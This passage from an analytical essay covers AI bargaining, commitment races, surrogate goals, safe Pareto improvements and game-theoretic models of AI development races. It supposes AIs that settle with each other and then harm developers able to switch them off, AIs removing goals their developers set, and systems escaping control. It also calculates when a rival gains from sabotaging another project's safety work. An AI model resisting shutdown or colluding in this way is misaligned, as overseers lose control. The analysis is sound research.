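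An obvious objection is that people rarely fight to the death over such things. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could commit by altering its own code, could prove its commitment more easily than a person can, and might be harder to punish. The claim about proof is doubtful for present systems, because nobody can inspect a neural network and confirm what it will do in a crisis. Without proof, B may treat a real commitment as a bluff, which makes a collision more likely. Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

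Others have hoped that a superintelligent AI would solve this problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an AI make its own commitment before simulating its rival, to avoid being influenced. In April 2025 its author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw. This leaves the more modest claim that a slight conflict between the two sides' commitments need not become a disaster.

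### Why two AIs might agree, and why they might not

Fights destroy things that both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer. Suppose A and B could fight over a prize worth 100, A would win with probability 0.6, and the fight would do 20 worth of damage to each side. After subtracting the damage, A expects to gain 40 from fighting and B expects to gain 20. Any division of the prize that gives A between 40 and 80 is better for both than fighting.

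AIs might be able to reach such a deal in ways that people can't. They could show each other their programs, or jointly build a new system that holds the disputed resources and enforces the terms. But the deal might not protect their developers. If neither AI cares about the developers, the two might stop threatening each other and still harm anyone who could switch them off.

Private information can make a deal impossible. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 and B thinks its own chance is 0.7, A will accept no less than 60 and B no less than 50, but there is only 100 to divide. Talking may not correct the mistake, because each gains by exaggerating its strength. A could prove its strength by revealing a flaw it found in B's software, but B would then repair the flaw.

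A deal can also fail because one side cannot commit to keeping it. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning a fight is 0.6 today and will be 0.9 next month. By then a fight would be worth −10 to B, so A could demand the whole prize and B would have to accept. If A cannot commit today to not making that demand, B does better by fighting now, when a fight is worth 20 to B. Fast AI progress makes this problem worse, because the balance of power may change before anyone can set up a way to enforce the deal.

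Even when the facts are known and promises are reliable, the sides may disagree about what is fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

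Different bargaining rules can produce very different divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing time, and both get nothing if they fight. A could use all 100 units, but B could use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, because that division maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, which is two thirds of what each could use. If each commits to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7 units, more than the 100 available.

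B could limit the damage by sometimes accepting a demand it considers unfair. If A demands 66.7 and B accepts with a probability just under three quarters, A expects slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing by asking for more than B's idea of a fair share. The two would still fight about a quarter of the time if A sincerely believed in its own rule. B's policy also wouldn't deter A if A had committed before learning of it.

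### Surrogate goals

Some researchers have looked for ways to make failed negotiations less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one in 2016 at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with conflict between AIs, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the idea the next year as "surrogate goals".

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her values so that she also hates the thought of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. If she hates it enough and Bob knows this, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still hand over the money, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless metal sphere rather than killing her.

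People cannot easily change what they care about, so the idea suits AIs better. Suppose Project A lets its AI handle negotiations, and Project B threatens to injure A's researchers unless the AI hands over computing time worth 30.

1. At first, the AI gives in 60 per cent of the time. When it refuses, B carries out the threat half the time, which costs A 100. A's expected loss is 18 in computing time and 20 in injuries.
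2. A then makes its AI care as much about B burning a certain sum of B's own money as it does about the injuries. A picks a sum that would cost B as much as attacking the researchers.
3. B learns of this and threatens to burn the money. The AI still gives in 60 per cent of the time.
4. When the AI refuses and B follows through, B loses money and nobody gets hurt. A's expected loss falls from 38 to 18, and B does as well as before.

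B has no reason to resist the change, whereas it might punish A for adopting a policy of never giving in. But B also has no reason to switch to the new threat, since both threats work equally well. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests that A could make its AI slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

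They also tested whether language models can follow such a policy. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a user, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. Explaining the policy to the model worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. In separate conversations, a model checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as the corresponding ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten version. The final conversation therefore contained no sign that the original threat was harmless. Training GPT-3.5 on suitable examples matched its usual responses slightly better, but changed its behaviour by about 9 percentage points in unrelated situations where someone might burn money, compared with at most 1 to 5 points for the three-step method.

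The results are only weak evidence about future AIs. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old, and they could only give in or refuse. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until Oesterheld and colleagues told them not to. Threateners could not choose which threat to make, so the experiment did not test whether B would switch.

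B's choice of threat depends on how much it would lose by carrying out each one, which A may not know. Suppose B would lose 50 by burning the money. If B is afraid of prison, violence might mean a loss of 80, so B will switch to threatening to burn the money, but it may also make more threats because it has less to lose by carrying them out. If B is reckless and would lose only 20 through violence, it will keep threatening violence. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats such private information as one of two main obstacles, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener who alone knows what it would lose by carrying out each threat.

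B must also believe that the AI's new goal is real. A has an incentive to hide the goal once the AI has it, because B cannot exploit a weakness it doesn't know about. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. The AI may later want to remove the goal to avoid being exploited, so A would have to prevent that too.

Another difficulty is that one threat can have several targets. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, but a threat to make Alice's sphere affects only Alice, so Bob may prefer the death threat. Similarly, a threat to kill A's safety researchers could put pressure on A, its government and the researchers' families, but only A's AI would care about the burned money.

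If B demands that A do less safety work, a surrogate goal protects the researchers but not their work, because the AI gives in as often as before, and A's system becomes less safe each time.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the two sides would have played the original game, so nobody has to predict who would have yielded.

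That matters because the sides disagree about predictions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares a game of Chicken with a trivial game that pays each player $5, and notes that the better game depends on how the players would resolve the Chicken. With the payoffs used above, an agreement to yield would give each side 3. If each expects the other to back down, each expects 5 from playing on, so both will reject the agreement.

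Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how to avoid this. They add one option to Chicken: B can concede completely, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this alone, because yielding always gives it more. But it produces the largest total, as might happen if B closed its project and A could use all the chips. The two sides then make a binding agreement:

1. Each secretly writes down "insist" or "yield". These words have no effect except through the agreement.
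2. If A writes "insist" and B writes "yield", B concedes completely and A pays it 3, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. If they write the reverse, B still concedes, and A pays it 5.
3. If both write "yield", B concedes and A pays it 4.
4. If both write "insist", a lottery decides what happens. To produce the payoffs below, it must lead to a real collision with probability 5/12 and to mutual yielding otherwise.

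| What they choose | Chicken (A, B) | With the agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A insists, B yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A yields, B insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is better for either side in any situation, so both sides should choose as they would in ordinary Chicken. Neither side ends up worse off in any row, and at least one always gains.

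The improvement depends on B's extra option. In ordinary Chicken, every outcome except a collision has a total payoff of 6, so payments between the sides cannot make both better off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore bring in an outside investor. If both sides insist, they carry out one of the peaceful outcomes, worth 6 in total, and pay the investor 24. This leaves each with −9, the same as after a collision, but without any attack. The investor pays both sides in advance for this promise. If the investor thinks each side will insist with probability one sixth, the promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds, and each side receives one third, which it keeps whatever happens.

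In theory, this works because the sides can turn any harm into a payment. Two companies could perhaps sign such a contract over a delayed product launch, but no court would enforce one over violence against each other's staff. Two states would struggle to find an investor that could make either of them pay.

The sides must also agree on which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments make safe Pareto improvements far more common in randomly generated games, but also tend to make choosing between them harder, because any gain can go to either side. The sides therefore disagree about fairness again, but failing to agree now does less harm, because they can always fall back on the original game.

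The theory also assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. This is reasonable once a game has begun, but it may not hold beforehand. If A knows in advance that an agreement will make any clash less harmful, it may enter the game with a larger demand.

The same temptation arises in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), where each side writes a program that negotiates for it. If the programs' demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, they look for an outcome that both sides prefer to the clash. Suppose each program demands 60 out of 100. They might settle on 40 each, which is what either side would have got by conceding. If side A knows this will happen, it has less to lose by demanding 60. Side B may therefore refuse to renegotiate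 unless A can show that it would have demanded 60 anyway.

Practical work on these ideas is at an early stage. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), CLR held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out plans to test whether current models reason in ways that would rule out such agreements. Developers could also rule them out by accident. Strictly banning an AI from changing its own goals is a sensible safety measure, but it would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when its developers were unable to approve one.

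## What models of the race predict

Two rival AI projects could both build unsafe systems without threatening each other, because safety work takes time and each knows the other might finish first. Formal models of the race estimate how much safety each side would give up for this reason alone, and whether fear of a shared catastrophe would limit how much they give up.

### How competition cuts safety without threats

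*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *x* − *s* finishes first. Its system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

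A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Cutting corners helps a team more when μ, the maximum capability, is small. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so if μ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat a fully cautious rival of any capability. If μ is 10, it usually can't.

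Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them are in the same position and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, its system is now more likely to fail. That costs it ε/*n*.

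The gain equals the loss at *s* = μ/(*en*), and if this value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is also 0.5. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would be 0.5 if both chose complete safety, but either team could then raise its own payoff by cutting safety slightly.

Teams that know only their own capability choose *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore stays ahead only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so a team with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions.

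The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, but they lower it when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

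Surprisingly, *Racing to the Precipice* finds that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. As the last row of the table shows, making all capabilities public can be more or less risky than each team knowing only its own, depending on the model's parameter values.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that teams in a weak position take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a participant's position in a short, stylised race. However, the analyses were exploratory, and the experiment focused on risks to the participants rather than to everyone.

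The model of Armstrong and colleagues also limits how much a team can fear a disaster. Because *e* cannot exceed 1, a team at full enmity considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success. The model therefore can't show what teams would do if they thought human extinction was much worse than coming second.

### When knowing the rival's progress helps

In that model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change this for a race between two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores after subtracting safety, state 1 wins with probability

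e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives state 1 a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and an 88 per cent chance if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win.

Luck makes corner-cutting less attractive, because the extra speed raises the chance of winning by less. If neither state knows its own capability, enmity is at its maximum and μ is 1, the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a disaster risk of zero at *m* = 1, 31 per cent at *m* = 5 and 42 per cent at *m* = 10. The risk approaches 50 per cent as luck disappears, which matches Armstrong and colleagues' result for two teams.

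Luck also changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and drop most of their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer on average than private knowledge, unless the race is very decisive. Overestimating a rival can also be dangerous. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

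Pairs of rivals differ widely around this average. The top American companies are only weeks apart, so more openness would probably confirm to them that cutting corners could decide the race. More openness might calm the United States and China, which seem to be several months apart. Sarah Kreps's case for a more open race, discussed earlier, is therefore stronger for the two countries than for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

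A large gap between rivals isn't always safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, predicts that a moderately hostile state that is behind will not use a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous if everyone's safety depends heavily on the eventual loser's precautions, because each side can leave that burden to the other.

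### Whether fear of a shared catastrophe restrains the race

It seems obvious that a large enough catastrophe would make both sides slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. He models two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

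- *V* is the value of AGI if it stays under control.
- π is the probability that it does. (It has nothing to do with circles.)
- *S* is the follower's share of that value, from 0 to 1.
- *D* is the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe.
- *I* is what the leader spends to deploy.

The expected payoffs are then:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Both payoffs contain the same term, −(1 − π)*D*, because the follower suffers from the leader's catastrophe as much as the leader does. A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. Subtracting (1 − π)*D* from both sides of that comparison removes it, which leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* larger than *I*. The state therefore deploys once *V* passes the preemption threshold:

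*V*ₚ = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

This holds as long as *S* is below one half. *D* does not appear in it, so doubling the size of the catastrophe changes nothing. But a state with no rival would deploy only if the leader's payoff was above zero, which requires *V* to be above

*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

Tan calls the range between *V*ₚ and *V*ₛ the suicide region, because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Suppose the follower gets nothing (*S* = 0), the leader loses 1 by deploying, each side loses 100 in a catastrophe, and AGI stays under control with probability 0.9. Then *V*ₚ is 1.11 and *V*ₛ is 12.2. If *V* is 5, the leader expects 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, while the follower expects −10. Both expect to do worse than if nobody had deployed, but the leader expects to do better than the follower by 3.5.

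A planner who cared equally about both states would wait until *V* reached 23.3, because a catastrophe would hurt both. So even a state that accounted for its own possible loss would deploy too early.

Two of Tan's proofs contain slips. In Proposition 3, he writes the width of the suicide region as *V*ₚ − *V*ₛ and says that it grows with *D*. With the numbers above, that difference is −11.1 and gets more negative as *D* rises. The width should be *V*ₛ − *V*ₚ, which does grow with *D*. His condition for the region to exist is also wrong, because it includes *V*, which should not affect the comparison of the two thresholds. The correct condition, for *S* below one half, is that *D* is larger than *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)). When the follower gets nothing, any *D* above zero is enough. Neither slip affects the cancellation of *D*.

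If each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the cancellation no longer holds and the incentives are worse. With *S* = 0, leading then has an extra advantage equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of staying under control, so a larger *D* makes each state hurry more. Suppose A thinks its own system would stay under control with probability 0.9 and B's with probability 0.8. The extra advantage is 10, which is more than the cost of deploying, so A should deploy even if AGI is worthless. It expects to lose 11 by leading and 20 by following. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has justified taking part in the race partly by pointing to someone less trustworthy.

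Tan proposes changing the payoffs. If the follower received about 48 per cent of AGI's value, the preemption threshold in the example would rise to the planner's 23.3. Alternatively, a regulator could require a deposit from each developer, who would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be 2*D*, or 200, which he concedes nobody could pay if *D* represented global ruin. But his formula assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system fails, whereas under the rule he describes, deploying without a certificate is enough. If the loss is certain, the deposit need only be 2(1 − π)*D*, or 20 in the example. That could still be impossibly large for an extinction risk, but it makes the proposal more practical for smaller disasters.

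### If the rival might wait

The follower's payoff is what a state gets after its rival has deployed. Tan compares it with the leader's payoff, which assumes that if A waits, B deploys. If that is true, A can't prevent the risk by waiting, so it makes sense to ignore *D*. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't attack may keep the peace. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun, so each side should expect the other to continue.

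This can be relaxed by supposing that if A waits, there is a probability *q* that nobody deploys, and that both sides then get 0. With *S* = 0, A's expected payoff from waiting is −(1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*. A does better by deploying only if *V* is above

(*I* + *q*(1 − π)*D*) / π

At *q* = 0 this is Tan's preemption threshold, 1.11. At *q* = 0.5 it is 6.67, and at *q* = 1 it is 12.2, the point at which deploying becomes worthwhile for a state with no rival. *D* cancels out only if A is certain that B will deploy. When the catastrophe is very large, even a small chance of mutual waiting raises the threshold substantially, to 6.67 when *D* is 1,000 and *q* is 0.05.

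*D* also no longer cancels out if B is certain to deploy but does so later, with a safer system. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, and reaching 0.95 takes about 30 per cent longer than reaching 0.9. If A's waiting gives B that extra time and B spends it on safety research, A's threshold is again 6.67. *D* therefore cancels out only if B deploys at once, or at least makes no safety progress during the delay.

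This matters for Tan's claim that "warning shots", meaning limited AI disasters, would not slow the race unless they changed the payoffs in some other way. If a warning shot doubled both states' estimate of *D* from 100 to 200, the threshold would stay at 1.11 with *q* at zero, but rise from 6.67 to 12.2 with *q* at 0.5. The warning shot could also raise *q*, since each state might expect the other to be more careful. But if each believed that only its rival was careless, the warning shot could instead make both speed up, as Tan warns.

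B is making the same calculation about A, so *q* depends on what each expects of the other. In the table below, *V* is again 5. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being the leader.

| *V* = 5 | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −10, −6.5 |
| A deploys | −6.5, −10 | −8.25, −8.25 |

This is a trust dilemma. The same calculation for other values of *V* gives four ranges:

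| Value of AGI | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 1.11 | Neither side wants to deploy. |
| 1.11 to 12.2 | Trust dilemma: mutual waiting and mutual deployment are both stable. |
| 12.2 to 23.3 | Prisoner's dilemma: both deploy, though both would prefer mutual waiting. |
| Above 23.3 | Both deploy and on average both gain. |

The suicide region is a trust dilemma if both sides can choose to wait. Tan treats its growth with *D* as bad news because states can deploy at a loss over a wider range, but mutual waiting would also be stable over that whole range. If *D* doubles to 200, the boundary rises from 12.2 to 23.3, and every case that was a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain the race, but only between rivals who each have some reason to expect the other to hold back.

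### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives *w*, while the other receives *l*. Both lose *c* if at least one accelerates. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half.

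A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*w* − *l*) from its better chance of winning, and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With *w* at 100, *l* at 40 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 12, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 5 and a trust dilemma when *c* is 20.

If the rival has already accelerated, the country loses *c* whatever it does. It then compares 58 − *c* at the normal pace with 70 − *c* at the accelerated one, and *c* cancels just as *D* does in Tan's model. The two models differ little in their mathematics, but they differ in what each side should expect from the other. Tan presents his result as different because Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race, while he describes a race in progress. But a country can still slow down after the race has started, so being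 in a race doesn't settle what each side should expect.

Abraham and colleagues' weakest assumption is that one accelerating country causes the whole cost *c*, and a second adds nothing to it. They accept that changing this would change the game. Suppose the cost is 5 if one country accelerates and 25 if both do. If its rival held back, a country would get 77 by accelerating and 70 by holding back. If its rival accelerated, it would get 45 by accelerating and 53 by holding back. Each country would want to accelerate only if the other did not, so the game would be Chicken, and each would be tempted to commit to accelerating first.

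They also let the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI. Let *p* be the probability that a round passes without AGI. Suppose the countries agree to hold back, and both accelerate from then on if either breaks the agreement. In a round without AGI, the ordinary benefits of AI are worth 2 to each country if both hold back, 1 to each if both accelerate, and 3 to a country that accelerates alone. With the gain of 12 and the cost of 5 used above, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Over repeated rounds, a country gains by breaking the agreement if *p* is 0.5 but not if *p* is 0.9, because the harmful race that followed would probably last many rounds.

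Agreements of this kind would therefore be most stable when AGI is still far away. Two projects that expect to finish within weeks of each other have few rounds left in which to punish a broken promise. Countries also have to detect a broken promise before they can punish it, and Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation will be hard to sustain without ways to check what the other side is doing. Tan thinks such checks could backfire near the end of the race. The leader can take its time if monitoring shows that its rival is years away, but a state that is behind and sees that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

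In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every kind of mental work, is inherently a trust dilemma. They assume, as people who want the United States to race usually do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and mainly want to survive. They argue that if these assumptions hold, a state has to get past three dangers to win. Its rivals may go to war to stop it, it may lose control of the system, and the people who control the system may destroy the state's democracy.

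These dangers grow with the advantage a state hopes to gain. A system that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. If its abilities improved slowly, rivals would catch up before it gave anyone a decisive advantage, so a state seeking that advantage would have to improve them quickly, which makes control hardest. A rational state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing.

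In this model, the race is a trust dilemma if a state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than try to build it alone. Suppose that, relative to mutual restraint, success is worth 50 and failure −100. If the state has a 0.8 chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, it avoids all of them about half the time, and racing alone has an expected value of −23. If each chance is 0.9, the expected value is about 9, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma again. A fairly small difference in confidence can therefore reverse the result, and people who favour a race are usually more confident.

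The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that states mainly want to survive. This excludes a government that wants to dominate others. It also treats a concentration of power at home as a loss, but an official who expects to share that power may see it as a gain. Katzke and Futerman argue against advocates of racing using the advocates' own premises, so they don't have to show that those premises are true. Someone who doubts that AI would give a decisive military advantage, as James Fearon does, can reject both the case for racing and their reply to it.

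*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a ban on superintelligence becomes each state's own best choice. Each of two states either pauses, which means building with complete safety, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1 and, in the most hostile version of the model, losing without one is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1.

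The results depend on how far ahead the leading state is. In the case with little uncertainty, two equally capable states each have an even chance of winning if they choose alike. A state that pauses while the other races has only an 18 per cent chance. If one state has a lead that would give it an 88 per cent chance when both choose alike, it can pause against a racing rival and still win 62 per cent of the time. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the values of *C* above which each state would pause:

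| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | Above 1.59 | Above 8.86 |
| State with the lead | Always | Above 1.35 |
| State that is behind | Above 3.56 | Above 16.4 |

Two equal states can be in one of three situations, depending on *C*. Below 1.59, both race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 1.59 and 8.86, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does, which is "Safe Harmony". An unequal pair can also reach "Subversion", in which the leading state pauses and the other races to overtake it. With the lead in the table, this happens when *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56. Above 3.56, both pause without needing to trust each other, because the leading state would pause in any case.

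A catastrophe that killed everyone would presumably be far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so the model, taken literally, implies that even equal rivals should pause without any agreement. They aren't pausing, which suggests that governments put the risk well below 15 per cent, don't believe the catastrophe would be that bad, or aren't making the kind of calculation the model assumes. Pausing would be easier still if states were less confident that a lead would be decisive. If a given lead has a weaker effect on the chance of winning (the uncertainty parameter σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2), the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16.

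The model's weakest point is how it represents a pause. Both states stop taking risks, but one of them still builds superintelligence and wins the full prize. A real ban could delay those benefits for decades. If neither state ever built the system, and each thought this no better than losing safely, two equal states would keep to a mutual ban only if *C* were above 5.67, rather than 1.59. If a pausing state instead still built the system but faced a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threshold would rise only from 1.59 to about 2. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations someone always builds it, so σ affects only who wins.

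They think a ban is becoming more plausible because people take the danger more seriously. They point to the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, American opinion polls, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park that November. This is good evidence of public and official concern, but weaker evidence that any government now fears losing control of AI more than losing the race. The model depends on that comparison.

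*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds powerful new weapons that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation to stop AGI from spreading becomes possible only after the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

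Root's condition for cooperation, that both states care enough about a shared danger, is therefore close to that of Roussel and colleagues. His weakest assumption is that two governments make all the important choices. Accumulating risk may persuade Washington and Beijing to cooperate, but neither controls every company that could build the system. Root also finds that repeated rounds make competition worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that they can make restraint possible. Repetition helps only if the states gain enough from restraint in the meantime to fear losing it. A state that expects a sudden breakthrough or a surprise attack has less reason to count on those gains.

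## Whether a rival gains from the other side's safety work

A project in a race has a reason to neglect its own safety work, but it may not want its rival to do the same. Suppose Project A is about to finish first, and Project B can make A's system more or less likely to stay under its developers' control. Whether B should help or hinder depends on how B would fare if A's developers kept control and if they lost it.

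### What the follower gets

In Tan's model, a follower that receives no share of AGI's value has an expected payoff of

−(1 − π)*D*

where π is the probability that the leader's system stays under control and *D* is each side's loss in a catastrophe. If *D* is 100 and A's safety work raises π from 0.90 to 0.95, B's payoff improves from −10 to −5. B has lost the race either way, so all it can still gain is a lower risk of suffering from A's mistakes. With a share of AGI's value, B would gain even more, because it would collect that share only if A's system stayed under control.

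Other models make similar assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them have at stake, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that a catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team prefers a safe rival unless its enmity toward that rival, *e*, is at its maximum of 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates each team's expected payoff in that model. With two teams and *e* at 0.5, the payoff is three quarters of the probability of avoiding disaster, with two thirds of it coming from the team's own victories and one third from its rival's.

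When safety work slows a company down, its rivals become more likely to win and face less risk from that company. In Gan's calibration, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08. If one of three equally advanced companies spent an extra year on safety, the chance of winning would rise from 33 to about 42 per cent for each of the other two. A rival that used a threat to stop this work would lose both benefits.

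B might even benefit from sharing its safety findings with A, provided they don't make A faster. *Information in risky technology races* suggests that policymakers share safety knowledge with the leader in races where the loser could cause the disaster. If B thinks its own system is safer than A's, it also sees an extra advantage in deploying first, which would shrink if A became safer. In Tan's model, that advantage is worth 15 if B puts its own chance of keeping control at 0.95 and A's at 0.80. It falls to 5 if A's chance rises to 0.90.

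A may still do too little safety work, since it counts only its own losses and ignores B's. But this gives B a reason to pay or persuade A to do more.

### When a safe rival is worse than a catastrophe

Tan writes that the winner would take away the loser's sovereignty, but the follower's payoff includes no loss for this. His model can be extended with a quantity *K*, which is B's loss if A keeps control of its system and uses it to dominate B. B's expected payoff is then

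−π*K* − (1 − π)*D*

Raising π replaces some of B's risk of *D* with a risk of *K*. If *K* is 150 and *D* is 100, raising π from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers B's expected payoff from −145 to −147.5, so B would gain from sabotaging A's safety work. If B gets no share of AGI's value, it gains from such sabotage only if *K* is larger than *D*. If B gets a share *S* of a value *V*, *K* has to be larger than *D* + *SV*.

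The table shows B's payoff with *D* at 100. The last column assumes that nobody else builds the system.

| Loss from domination (*K*) | A's system is less safe (π = 0.90) | A's system is safer (π = 0.95) | A's project stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| 100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 150 | −145 | −147.5 | 0 |

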